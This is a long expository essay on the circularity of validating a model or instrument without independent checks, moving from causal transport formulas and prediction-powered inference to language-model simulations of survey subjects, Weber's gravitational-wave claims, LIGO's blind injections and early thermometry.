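Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, discuss applying the result of a trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average. Suppose that in the trial, a treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among people under 50 and by 30 points among older people. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are under 50, the average effect there is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 points. If only 40% of New Yorkers are under 50, according to a census, the average effect in New York should be 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 points.

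Pearl and Bareinboim call the general rule a transport formula:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

P denotes probabilities in the experimental population and P* those in the target. The treatment is x, the outcome is y, and z is a subgroup, here an age group. The expression do(x) means that an experimenter set the treatment, which matters because people who choose a treatment themselves may differ from others in ways that affect their recovery. P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of recovery in age group z when experimenters give treatment x, as measured in Los Angeles, and P*(z) is the share of New Yorkers in that age group. The sum runs over all age groups. The effect of 22 points is the formula's result with the treatment minus its result without it.

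Demographers have done this arithmetic for over a century. It seems to meet both requirements for avoiding circularity, since a census is easy to obtain and does not show what the treatment would do in New York. But the arithmetic assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both cities.

### Where the populations may differ

Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions visible with a selection diagram. Investigators take an ordinary causal diagram and add a node marked S, with an arrow to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. In the example, an S points to age, because something has brought older people to New York. The investigators also assume that the mechanism producing recovery is the same in both cities, so they draw no arrow from S to recovery.

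Their second example shows how much the placement of the S matters. Suppose nobody recorded age, but the investigators have scores from a language test on which older people tend to do better. The treatment works as before, adding 10 points for people under 50 and 30 for older people, and language skill doesn't change its effect. In Los Angeles, half the people are under 50. Of these, 20% pass the test, compared with 80% of the older half. The effect then averages 26 points among those who pass and 14 among those who fail. In New York, 65% pass, so reweighting by test result gives 0.65 × 26 + 0.35 × 14 = 21.8 points.

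There are at least two possible reasons for New York's higher pass rate. New Yorkers may be no older than people in Los Angeles but learn languages earlier, so that half of those under 50 pass. In that case the true effect is 20 points, as in Los Angeles. Or they may learn at the usual age while three quarters of them are over 50, in which case the true effect is 25 points. The formula gives 21.8 in both cases, which is wrong. Weighting by age would be right in either case, but nobody measured age, and the pass rate fits both explanations. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that investigators need to know which mechanism produced the difference between the populations, because the statistics alone do not determine the right formula.

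Once investigators have drawn the diagram, they can apply the procedure in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), which returns a correct transport formula whenever the diagram permits one. The paper also gives examples of diagrams that permit none. The extreme cases match the two conclusions of the circular argument. If an S points to every variable, the populations may have no mechanism in common and the experiment can't help. If observations of the target are enough to work out the effect, which Pearl and Bareinboim call trivial transportability, the experiment is redundant. The formula is useful only between these extremes, where investigators know that some mechanisms are the same but cannot work out the effect from observations of the target alone.

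### The parameter objection

Khosrowi argues that reweighting doesn't avoid the circularity, because it corrects only for how common an influential factor is and assumes that the factor acts the same way in both populations.

In his example, supplementary teaching may make schooling more effective in one place by helping pupils review their lessons. In another place, classmates may look down on pupils who need it, so that they lose confidence and do worse in tests. Let W be the weekly hours of supplementary teaching, and let the effect of a school programme on test scores be *b* + *g*W, where *b* is the part of the effect that does not depend on W and *g* is the amount that each hour adds. If *b* = 2, *g* = 1 and W = 3 in the experiment, the effect is 5 points. Pupils in the target get only one hour, so reweighting predicts 2 + 1 = 3 points. But if the stigma makes *g* equal to −1 there,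 the true effect is 2 − 1 = 1 point. The prediction is three times the true effect, even though the investigators measured W perfectly in both places.

They could avoid this error by measuring *g* in the target. But *g* describes how the programme's effect changes with W, so they would need to know the effect for at least two values of W. Suppose they run the programme with some pupils who have one hour of supplementary teaching and some who have two, and compare each group with similar pupils outside the programme. They find effects of 1 point and 0 points, so *g* = −1. But the effect of 1 point is already the answer they wanted, so they no longer need the original experiment. Khosrowi makes the same point about factorial experiments, in which researchers vary both the treatment and W.

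Observational data might replace a new experiment if some pupils in the target already attended such a programme. The investigators would then have to assume that nothing else influences both W and the size of the effect. For example, the estimate of *g* would be too high if ambitious parents both paid for extra hours and helped their children benefit from the programme.

A defender of reweighting could instead look for an easily observed variable that correlates with *g* and adjust for that. Khosrowi doubts that many such variables exist, since a trait like sensitivity to stigma may be observable only once the programme has begun. Even if investigators found one, they would need to know that it was related to *g* in the same way in both populations. The language test failed because its relation to age could likewise differ between the cities.

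### What the diagram contributes

None of this refutes the transport formula. If *g* differs in the target, the selection diagram needs an S pointing to test scores, and the formula no longer follows. The dispute is over whether anyone can justify leaving the S out. Pearl and Bareinboim assume that investigators have the knowledge to do so, and admit that this knowledge is more demanding than what an ordinary causal diagram requires. In his later paper, Khosrowi describes such methods as supplying valid forms of inference without the evidence needed to believe their premises.

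Pearl and Bareinboim's best reply is that someone who draws the diagram at least has to state the assumption. They complain that researchers like to publish lists of threats to external validity without stating their own assumptions. A teacher from the target school who saw a diagram with no S pointing to test scores could object that pupils there are ashamed of extra lessons.

Data can sometimes count against a diagram as well. If free nets reduce malaria only by getting people to hang nets over their beds, and nothing else affects both the nets and malaria, then households with equally many nets over their beds should have the same malaria rate whether or not they received free ones. If the rates differ, the diagram is wrong. Investigators can make this check only where some people already have nets. Similarly, the assumption about *g*, which most needs a test, can't be tested before any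 pupil in the target has joined the programme, because scores there are the same whether *g* is 1 or −1.

An investigator who cannot determine *g* may still be able to find bounds for it. If *b* is 2 in the target and *g* is somewhere between −1 and 1, a pupil with one hour of supplementary teaching gains between 1 and 3 points. That range would justify a cheap programme that is worthwhile for any gain above half a point, but not an expensive one that must raise scores by 2 points. Trials in several other districts would suggest how much *g* tends to vary. Interviews, which Khosrowi also recommends for this purpose, could show whether *g* is likely to be negative.

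### Measuring the model's errors

In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) propose a correction that uses the model's predictions for many target cases and the truth for a small random sample of cases from the same population. It doesn't require a diagram or a list of relevant features.

Suppose that a program uses satellite photographs to predict whether farmers have cleared each of 10,000 plots of forest. Its predictions average 0.62, meaning that it classes 62% of the plots as cleared. Surveyors then visit 200 other plots, chosen at random from the same forest. The program classes 60% of these as cleared, but the surveyors find that the true figure is 52%. The program therefore overstates clearing by 0.08 on average, and the corrected estimate is 0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54. In general,

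estimate = (average of *f* over the *N* unvisited plots) − (average of *f* − *Y* over the *n* visited plots)

where *f* is the program's prediction for a plot and *Y* is the truth. The result differs from the surveyors' own 0.52 because the program classed fewer of the visited plots as cleared than of the others, 60% against 62%. This suggests that the surveyors happened to visit slightly less cleared land than average, and the method allows for that.

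The program can be biased in any way, because the same bias appears in both terms and cancels out on average. Nobody has to know how the program works or why it errs. Its quality does affect the precision of the estimate. From the surveyors' visits alone, the 95% confidence interval (a range built by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time) is 0.52 ± 0.069. If the program is wrong about 12% of the plots, the corrected interval is 0.54 ± 0.048, and the surveyors would have to visit about 420 plots to match that precision without the program. If it is wrong about 30% of the plots, the corrected interval is 0.54 ± 0.076, which is wider than the interval from the visits alone.

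Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on real data, including 1,596 plots in the Amazon with reliable records. They treated most of the known answers as unknown and counted how many known answers the method needed to reach a given conclusion, such as that some deforestation had occurred.

| Question | Answers needed with predictions | Answers needed without | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | 316 | 799 | 60% |
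| Share of spiral galaxies | 189 | 449 | 58% |
| Deforestation in the Amazon | 21 | 35 | 40% |
| Age and income | 177 | 282 | 37% |
| Income and health insurance | 5,569 | 6,653 | 16% |
| Gene expression in yeast | 764 | 900 | 15% |

Intervals computed as if the predictions were the truth missed the true value in every application, so even accurate predictions need the correction.

The random sample justifies this correction, as the diagram justified reweighting. If the surveyors visited only plots near roads, the program's errors there might be very different from its errors deep in the forest. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a version for samples that differ from the target in a known way. It gives more weight to the kinds of case the sample has too few of, and assumes that cases with the same observed features have the same chance of each outcome in the sample and in the target. The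 transport formula rests on the same assumption, and Khosrowi's objection applies here too.

Investigators can use this method only if they can measure the quantity they care about in some target cases. To correct a prediction of aflatoxin's effect on people, for example, a toxicologist would have to give some people aflatoxin in a small trial. When measurements of the target are possible but expensive, the method avoids both parts of the circularity, because investigators don't have to show beforehand that the model is a good guide, and the model still reduces the number of measurements they need.

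### When the correction saves nothing

The program that was wrong about 30% of the plots made the estimate worse because the method relied on it too heavily. A later version of the method multiplies every prediction by a weight, λ. Setting λ = 0 leaves out the predictions, and λ = 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, and that with a suitable weight it is at least as precise as an estimate from the measured cases alone.

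The stronger the correlation, ρ, between the predictions and the truth, the fewer cases investigators need to measure. With the best weight and an unlimited supply of predictions, they need 1 − ρ² times as many measured cases as they would without predictions. A correlation of 0.9 saves 81% of the measurements, 0.5 saves 25%, and 0.3 saves 9%. Even the poor program's predictions correlate with the truth at about 0.4, so with the best weight they would save about 16% of the visits.

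But investigators don't know the best weight and must estimate it from the measured cases. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) question whether a sample too small to give a reliable average can be trusted for judging the predictions. The weighted version is guaranteed to improve on the measured cases alone only as the sample becomes very large, they show, although its developers had claimed that it always does. When the data follow a bell curve, it helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of measured cases. This threshold is 0.07 for 200 cases and 0.24 for 20.

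Estimating the weight and the average from the same cases also introduces a small bias and can make the confidence interval too narrow. Investigators can prevent this by using each half of the sample to set the weight for the other half, but this raises the threshold for 20 cases to 0.35. Mani and colleagues conclude that anyone using the method implicitly assumes the predictions are good enough. This is weaker than the assumptions reweighting requires, and if it is false, the answer becomes less precise but not systematically wrong.

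### Language models in place of people

Social scientists have begun to use language models as substitutes for the people they study. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers give the model a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old woman with a university degree, and ask how she would answer a survey question or behave in an experiment. Some give it a real person's interviews and earlier answers, and call the result a digital twin. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) mentions a company that advertises user research "without the users".

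*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to validate this practice. In the largest, Cui and colleagues had language models repeat 156 randomly selected experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. At those rates, a language model would be no more likely to report an effect where people show one than where they don't. Some of the non-significant human results may come from studies too small to detect a real effect, so the 83% figure probably overstates the rate of false positives. Even so, the language models resemble the rat tests that detected nearly every human carcinogen but rarely identified a chemical as non-carcinogenic.

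Hewitt and colleagues compared the effect sizes that language models predicted with the actual effect sizes in 70 preregistered survey experiments. The correlation between simulated and human effects was roughly 0.85 in their study and 0.5 in a study by Cui and colleagues, and in both the models overestimated the effects. The correlation can be high despite this error, because it would be perfect even if every simulated effect were exactly twice the real one. A researcher could therefore use the simulations to guess which of several messages will persuade the most people, but not how many people it will persuade.

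Other studies test predictions about individuals. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,000 people at length, built a simulation of each, and had both the people and their simulations answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. People don't give exactly the same answers two weeks apart, so the researchers divided each simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency and got 85%. If someone repeated 80% of their answers, a simulation scoring 85% would match 68% of that person's answers. Toubia and colleagues got 88% with 2,058 people and a set of behavioural economics experiments.

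These results come from particular language models and questions, and *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) describes the record as mixed. In that study, language models and people chose differently when they had to decide for themselves what to learn. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *AI Psychometrics*. They gave four language models, all now several generations old, a questionnaire about product recommendations on Amazon, and the answers mostly met the usual standards for such data. But each language model saw its earlier answers before giving the next, so some of the consistency in its answers may come from the procedure.

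*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) cites a study in which language models seemed to have human-like preferences in moral dilemmas, but many of those preferences reversed when researchers relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". People would be unlikely to change their minds because of the labels, which suggests that the models' human-like answers came from a different process than people's answers do.

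Reweighting doesn't correct a model's errors within each group. A pollster can ask a language model to answer for each age group and then average the answers using census figures, treating the simulated people as the experimental population and real people as the target. Suppose the model predicts that 60% of people under 50 and 40% of older people support a tax, and each group is half the population. The weighted average is 50%. If the real figures are 50% and 30%, the true average is 40%, and using the correct mix of ages doesn't remove the error because the model's prediction is 10 points too high in both groups. The transport formula requires simulated and real people of the same age to answer alike, which is what the pollster needs to establish.

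### Simulations with and without a human sample

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of dealing with this. In one, heuristic validation, researchers show that a language model matched people in some studies and then use it alone in similar ones. This is the argument from a track record, and as with the thirty carcinogens, it depends on whether the new case resembles the old ones. They add that a language model may have memorised published results from its training text, and so could do well on old experiments but badly on new ones. They argue that heuristic validation is unsuitable for confirming a hypothesis because it cannot rule out systematic bias, even under favourable conditions.

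In statistical calibration, researchers also collect answers from some real people and use them to correct the simulation's estimate, as in prediction-powered inference. Suppose a language model predicts that a leaflet raises support for a policy by 12 points among 10,000 simulated people. For 400 real participants drawn from the same population, it predicts 11 points, but the experiment with them finds 5. The model overestimated the effect among the real participants by 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 12 − 6 = 6 points. *Large Language Models* (2024), which develops a statistical framework for using language models in economics, also recommends collecting at least some human responses, so that simulated subjects amplify the human sample instead of replacing it.

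The gain may be small. Within a single experiment, it depends on how well the language model predicts each participant's answer, which the correlation of 0.85 between effects in different experiments does not measure. If the model's predictions for individuals correlate with their answers at 0.3, calibration replaces at most 9% of the participants. Hullman and colleagues also expect modest gains in many studies, because human behaviour varies so much.

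Researchers can also use simulations to decide which experiments to run on people. A language model might help them spot a confusing instruction or choose which of twenty leaflets to test. Used this way, the model has the same role as Metchnikoff's starfish larva, and a wrong suggestion leads to little worse than a disappointing experiment.

For some of the most ambitious proposals, there is no human sample to correct against. Hullman and colleagues list studies of attitudes in the past or future, of groups that are hard to reach, of questionnaires too long for most people, and of experiments too harmful to carry out. The problem is more serious for some of these than for others. Members of a small minority or a political elite are expensive to recruit, but a researcher who finds fifty of them and can treat them as a random sample can use their answers to correct the model's. She can divide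 a long questionnaire among several groups of people, though she then learns little about how one person's answers to different parts are related. If she predicts attitudes two years ahead, she can check the prediction after two years, but that is too late for anyone who had to act on it.

A language model's answers about past attitudes are harder to correct, because nobody can now survey the people of 1850, and the model's knowledge of them comes from those who wrote and whose writing survived. Researchers also couldn't ethically collect even a small human sample for a harsher version of the Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. They could show that the model predicted behaviour well in milder experiments, but they would have to assume that its errors stay the same as the treatment becomes more severe.

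## Testing an instrument on signals whose source is known

Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that large accelerating masses send out tiny ripples in space, called gravitational waves. When physicists began looking for these waves in the 1960s, nobody had ever detected one, so they had no measured cases with which to correct their instruments. They therefore had to show that a detector was reliable without knowing whether the waves were strong enough for it to detect.

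### Weber's aluminium bars

Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, built his detector around a large aluminium bar. Feiten explains in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that a passing gravitational wave should make the bar vibrate, and that crystals turned the vibration into an electrical signal. A wire suspension, a vacuum and a stack of lead and rubber disks isolated the bar from other disturbances. It still vibrated slightly when there was no wave, so Weber used two bars far apart and looked for coincidences, moments when both signals rose above a threshold at once. Some coincidences would happen by chance. He estimated how many by shifting one record in time and comparing the two again, since a wave could not cause coincidences between records of different moments.

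In 1969 Weber claimed to have detected about seven peaks a day, roughly a thousand times the rate that Einstein's theory suggested, according to Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*. The peaks seemed to follow a 24-hour cycle, as if they depended on whether his bar-shaped detectors were facing the centre of the galaxy. Franklin and Collins, in a joint chapter of 2016, cite a physicist who said that this cycle was the main thing that persuaded him and others to repeat the experiment. The cycle later disappeared, and Franklin notes that it should have lasted 12 hours in any case, because the Earth doesn't absorb gravitational waves. Six other groups looked for the waves and found none.

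### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed the physicists during the dispute. In *Changing Order* (1985), he argued that the six failures could not settle it. To know what a good detector should show, physicists had to know whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth. But they needed a good detector to find that out, and they could recognise one only by whether it gave the correct result. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (Franklin, 1999) summarises it as defining a correct outcome and a good apparatus in terms of each other.

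Weber's detector was good and his rivals' six were poor if the waves were there, but his was the poor one if they weren't. *Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins, 1981) points out that a physicist who found nothing could take this as evidence against the waves or as a sign of his own lack of skill. The rival experiments were also open to question, since physicists other than Weber criticised five of the six.

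Experimenters usually escape the regress because they can recognise success without settling anything controversial. Franklin and Collins give the example of a type of gas laser that a physicist might try for months to build without success. Everyone agreed that the laser worked once it could vaporise concrete.

A dispute from the 1660s shows what happens without such a sign. Boyd's *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* recounts it, drawing on the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer. Christiaan Huygens put a tube of water in the chamber of his air-pump and pumped out the air. Ordinary water fell, but water purged of dissolved air stayed up. Huygens took this as the mark of a good pump, while Robert Boyle took it as a sign that the pump had left air behind. Boyle saw the effect in London in 1663 but still had doubts, because the pump had no gauge and might have contained enough air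 to hold up three or four feet of water. In 2015 Michael Nauenberg repeated the experiment with a modern pump, and the purged water did fall, at a much lower pressure than ordinary water. He estimated that the old pumps left more than 0.15 of an atmosphere, which would support about five feet of water. Boyle's suspicion was therefore reasonable, and a gauge could have tested it without anyone first deciding how purged water behaves in a vacuum.

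Collins thought that the physicists of the 1970s had nothing like a gauge. Feiten lists some of the reasons they gave Collins for trusting or distrusting an experiment, including the experimenter's personality, history of failures, nationality and the prestige of his university. Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could establish whether a result was valid. But as Feiten objects, scientists may use unscientific criteria even when scientific ones exist.

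### Pulses of known strength

Weber's critics proposed a criterion that didn't depend on finding waves. They applied a brief electrostatic force of known strength to the bar and checked whether their analysis detected the vibration. Franklin calls this calibration and defines it, in a passage Boyd quotes, as "the use of a surrogate signal to standardize an instrument".

According to Franklin, the critics could detect these pulses and Weber could not. The main difference was that the critics analysed the signal with a linear algorithm, while Weber preferred a nonlinear one, which could count one large disturbance several times as the vibration died away. When the critics tried his algorithm, they could not find the pulses either. Franklin may put this too strongly, since he also reproduces a figure from Weber's group in which one applied pulse crosses the threshold repeatedly. But Weber admitted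 that the linear algorithm was better at finding short pulses.

Weber still defended his algorithm because it found more coincidences in his data than the linear one did. He argued that real waves must therefore come in longer pulses than his critics expected. If so, a test with short pulses was weak evidence about which algorithm was better at detecting waves. The physicists now had to decide what the waves were like before they could decide whether anyone had detected them, much as Collins's regress would predict.

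The critics had also run Weber's algorithm on their own data and found no waves. A group led by Ronald Drever looked for longer pulses and found none. Two physicists, Kafka and Schnupp, built an experiment as similar to Weber's as possible, used both kinds of algorithm, and still found nothing. James Levine pointed out that an algorithm that counts each disturbance several times does so for both noise and waves, so it does not make the waves easier to distinguish.

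### Whether a pulse acts like a wave

The pulse experiment is a known-answer test, which tries a method on a case where investigators know the right answer, or ground truth, independently of the method. Here the ground truth was that somebody had applied a certain force to the bar at a certain time. Passing the test shows that the detector and its analysis respond to such a force. The conclusion that they would also respond to a gravitational wave depends on the further premise that the pulse and the wave affect the instrument in the same way. Programmers who test a simulation on a problem with a known solution need a similar premise, as do researchers who test an interpretability method on a network they built themselves.

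Collins accepted that the premise is usually too obvious to mention. Someone who calibrates a voltmeter with known voltages assumes that an unknown voltage will affect it in the same way, and nobody would dispute that. But he argued that Weber could have disputed it for the bars, and that Weber weakened his own case by accepting the pulses. Another researcher did object that a force on one end of a bar is not equivalent to a wave acting on the whole bar, and he tried to calibrate his own detector with the changing gravitational pull of a small rotating bar. Collins replied that Weber could have rejected this test too, because the pull of a nearby mass is not a gravitational wave.

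The premise needs support that doesn't depend on having already detected waves, and a theory of the instrument can provide it. A bar detector works in two stages. A wave makes the bar vibrate, and then the crystals, amplifiers and computer turn the vibration into a result. The second stage depends on ordinary mechanics and electronics, which work the same way whatever set the bar vibrating, so the pulses test it directly. The first stage depends on how gravity acts on a solid body. *Schematizing the Observer and the Epistemic Content of Theories* (2019) argues that physicists need to know only how to measure the relative acceleration of neighbouring parts of a body, and how to rule out other causes such as passing lorries. For this they need general relativity's account of motion, but not its account of what produces the waves. A physicist could therefore accept the theory of the bar without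 having an opinion on whether Weber had detected waves.

This support holds only while both sides accept the theory of the instrument. Weber eventually questioned it. He suggested that a bar might contain stored energy that a wave could release, which would make his detector far more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Drever's group tested this by injecting pulses too weak to detect unless stored energy amplified them. None became detectable in two months. The group also injected five equal, stronger pulses in a row. If the first had used up stored energy, the later ones should have looked smaller, but they did not differ significantly.

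Drever's tests rely on the assumption that a pulse would release the energy if a wave would, and Weber could have denied that as well. But he would still have had to explain why waves did not release the energy in his critics' bars. Someone can always deny that a substitute signal resembles the real one, but the denial usually implies something else about the instrument that others can look for.

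### Records that could not contain a signal

Some of the most damaging evidence against Weber required no substitute signal. He reported coincidences between two detectors whose records turned out to have been made four hours apart. A gravitational wave travels at the speed of light and crosses the Earth in less than a twentieth of a second, so it could not have caused them. The mistake created an accidental known-answer test. The correct result was no signal, but Weber reported one. His critics could point this out without assuming anything about the length or shape of a wave, or how it acts on a bar.

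Weber also admitted to a programming error that had produced false coincidences between his own two detectors. The two mistakes show that his procedure could produce the result he was looking for without any waves, which the failed replications alone did not show. They do not prove that all his other coincidences were false.

Critics also suspected Weber of adjusting the threshold until a signal appeared. Richard Garwin and Levine showed by computer simulation that this could produce a positive result from noise. Franklin and Collins quote a physicist's story, which is not an eyewitness account, that Weber would try twelve ways of defining a signal and twenty thresholds, or 240 combinations. Noise alone exceeds its average by three standard deviations about once in 740 trials, so if the combinations were independent, there would be a 28% chance that at least one would do so. They would overlap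 heavily, so the true chance would be lower, but still much higher than for a single analysis.

Weber answered this charge in 1976 with nine days of data analysed at several thresholds. At the lowest threshold, with about 10,000 chance coincidences, the excess was 2.1 standard deviations. At two higher thresholds, with 1,069 and 62 chance coincidences, it was 3.0. These figures count against the idea that the signal depended on one carefully chosen threshold. But they all come from the same nine days, so they are not independent confirmations, and a fluke or a programming error could have affected all of them.

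### Secret signals

Later physicists used tests with known answers to check their own judgement as well as their instruments. LIGO, a pair of observatories in the United States, uses lasers to look for gravitational waves. Each observatory has two long arms at right angles, with mirrors at the ends, and a passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by different amounts. Physicists can imitate this by moving the mirrors. According to *The LIGO Open Science Center* (2014), they routinely did so thousands of times to test the calibration and the search programs.

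They also made a few blind injections. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) explains that the people analysing the data did not know whether there had been any. They therefore could not dismiss an interesting event as a test, or lower their standards because they knew it was real. Collins had stressed that an experiment depends on the experimenters' skill, and a blind injection tests some of that skill.

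*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) reports that one early injection fell in a period of strong ground motion, and a rule for excluding poor data removed it from the main list of events. The organisers revealed the injection before the analysts had searched the excluded data for significant events. The test showed that the search could find the signal, but not whether the analysts would have believed it was real.

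A second attempt went better. On 16 September 2010 the search found a strong candidate, which physicists nicknamed the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major. It was louder than any comparable chance coincidence they could produce by shifting the records in time, a technique Weber had also used. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) describes how they analysed it as a possible discovery and then learned that it was an injection.

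The Big Dog was an imperfect imitation. *Parameter estimation for compact binary coalescence signals* (2013) reports that the signal had the wrong sign at both LIGO sites, which made it inconsistent with the signal in Virgo, a detector in Italy, and that a software error set part of the waveform to zero. The search still found the event, but these mistakes made its source harder to infer, so the Big Dog was good enough for testing detection but less suitable for testing how well physicists could work out what had produced a signal.

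Injections also test a search only on waves that physicists know how to imitate. If real waves had an unexpected shape, as Weber claimed, a search might find every injection and still miss the real waves. Physicists reduce this risk by running some searches that assume very little about the shape.

### Calibrating with the phenomenon itself

Physicists normally calibrate LIGO by pushing its mirrors with light. Since they first detected gravitational waves in 2015, they have been able to compare this substitute with real waves. Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2026), in *GW240925 and GW250207*, used a wave from two merging black holes to calibrate the LIGO detector at Hanford, Washington. When the wave arrived in September 2024, a mistake in the detector's settings was distorting its output by up to about 20% in amplitude and 12 degrees in phase. The physicists estimated the distortion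 from the wave without using Hanford's light measurements. Their estimate agreed well with the one made using light, but was less precise.

This is direct evidence that the substitute and the wave act on the detector alike. It isn't completely independent, because the analysis assumes that general relativity correctly describes the wave's shape and relies on two other detectors calibrated in the usual way. If calibration with light made all three detectors overstate every signal by 5%, the physicists would simply think that the black holes were closer than they are. *Bayesian Calibration of Gravitational-Wave Detectors Using Null Streams Without Waveform Assumptions* (2025) describes a way to avoid assuming a waveform. In certain networks of detectors, physicists can combine the outputs so that any gravitational wave cancels out if the calibration is right, and whatever remains helps reveal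 errors.

When the gravitational wave of February 2025 arrived, the Hanford detector was still settling and there were no reliable measurements with light. Abac and colleagues had to infer both the detector's calibration and the properties of the black holes from the same signal. This comes closer to Collins's circle, but the other two detectors had reliable calibrations, which limited what they could conclude about Hanford.

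The philosopher Slobodan Perović found a more systematic mixture of calibration and measurement at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Physicists there measured the mass of the top quark, a heavy elementary particle, and also used its known mass to calibrate their detectors. They used each improved value in later calibrations. Perović concluded that Franklin was wrong to treat calibration as independent of an experiment's results, but he did not think this made the procedure circular. Each round used the best results of earlier rounds, as if it were a new instrument calibrated with an older one.

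Boyd replies that the process began with an independent value from the Tevatron, an older accelerator in the United States, and that physicists would have had little reason to trust the later rounds without it. This seems right, but it also matters how physicists use the calibrated detector. If they adjust it until its measurement of the top quark's mass matches the Tevatron's, they can't count that agreement as a new measurement of the mass. They can still use the detector to look for the Higgs boson, because the adjustment doesn't guarantee that they will find one.

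Physicists can also check an instrument before it can answer the main question. Boyd's example is KATRIN, a German experiment to measure the mass of the neutrino, a very light particle. In the first tests with its radioactive source, physicists kept the activity so low that they could not have detected a mass below about 6 electronvolts, although earlier experiments had already reached about 2. They checked that the source was stable, and two teams analysed the data separately and got results that agreed within 4%. Nobody could have judged the apparatus by whether it gave the desired neutrino mass, because it could not yet give a useful one.

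### How the dispute ended

By 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected Weber's claim. Collins attributes this partly to Garwin, who published his negative result much more forcefully than other groups had. A member of Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary paper saying they had looked and found nothing "would have just sunk without trace". On Collins's account, the individual results were ambiguous until Garwin encouraged the other groups to say that Weber was wrong. Calibration helped to end the dispute by limiting how physicists could interpret the results, but only once they accepted those limits.

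Franklin thinks the evidence made the outcome reasonable. The groups exchanged data and programs, checked one another's results, tried Weber's algorithm and found specific errors in his work. Together, this evidence answers the regress better than the pulses alone, because Weber had to explain away each piece differently. Longer waves might explain why his algorithm did poorly on short pulses, but they could not explain coincidences between records taken four hours apart.

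Collins's account is more convincing about when and how the argument stopped. According to Franklin, nobody in the field answered Weber's 1976 defence of his thresholds, and physicists treated his results as wrong. They may have been right not to spend more time on him, but they stopped before answering every argument. Collins denies having said that the critics were irrational. In their joint chapter, he and Franklin agree that the acceptance of scientific results has a social component, and now disagree mainly about historical method and what the people involved intended.

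The strict form of the regress, in which the disputed result is the only test of the detector, does not fit the Weber case because physicists had other tests, some of which did not require a substitute signal. The regress argument is still right that no single test could force Weber to give up, and that physicists had to judge when his explanations had become too implausible to pursue.

The known answers also have to come from somewhere, and Boyd, following the philosopher Uljana Feest, treats this as a separate problem from the circle that Collins described. An engineer can check a caliper on metal blocks of known width, but somebody had to measure the blocks with another instrument, which also needed calibrating. Each step may be free of circularity, but the chain has to begin with a measurement that nobody could check against an earlier standard.

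## Building a measure when nothing independent can check it

The people who made the first thermometers had no earlier standard to check them against. They could observe only the effects of temperature, such as the height of mercury in a glass tube.

In a 2004 book, the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang calls this difficulty the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "concerning laws"). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on the book, divides the problem into four steps. Investigators want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature. They can't observe X directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y, such as the height of the mercury in a thermometer. The inference requires a law, X = *f*(Y). But to find the form of *f* by experiment, they need values of both X and Y, and they have no values of X until they can measure it.

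Others call this the coordination problem, because it concerns how to connect a quantity in a theory with a procedure for measuring it. Tal (2013) points out in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* that the theory and the procedure seem to presuppose each other. The mercury is the model here and temperature is the target. The problem is worse than the toxicologist's, because she can count tumours in people, while the first makers of thermometers had no measured temperatures.

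### Thermometers that disagreed

To make a thermometer, one can mark the level of the liquid in melting ice as 0 and its level in boiling water as 100, and divide the space between into 100 equal parts. If *h* is the height of the liquid, and *h*₀ and *h*₁₀₀ are its heights at the two marks, the reading is

t = 100 × (h − h₀) / (h₁₀₀ − h₀)

This formula assumes that the liquid rises by the same amount for every degree. Thermometers with different liquids have to agree at 0 and 100, because their makers marked them that way, but they need not agree in between. The slides reproduce Chang's comparison of three liquids:

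| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

If mercury expands evenly as it warms, alcohol expands too little at first and catches up later. The same readings also fit alcohol expanding evenly and mercury unevenly, and nobody had a temperature obtained without a thermometer to show which was right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact about which liquid expands evenly, because "equal degrees" means nothing until people agree on a standard liquid.

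In 1772 the Genevan naturalist Jean-André De Luc tried to find the right liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water. He reasoned that equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should produce a mixture exactly halfway between. On his scale water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, so the mixture should have been at 40. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, and De Luc declared that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers.

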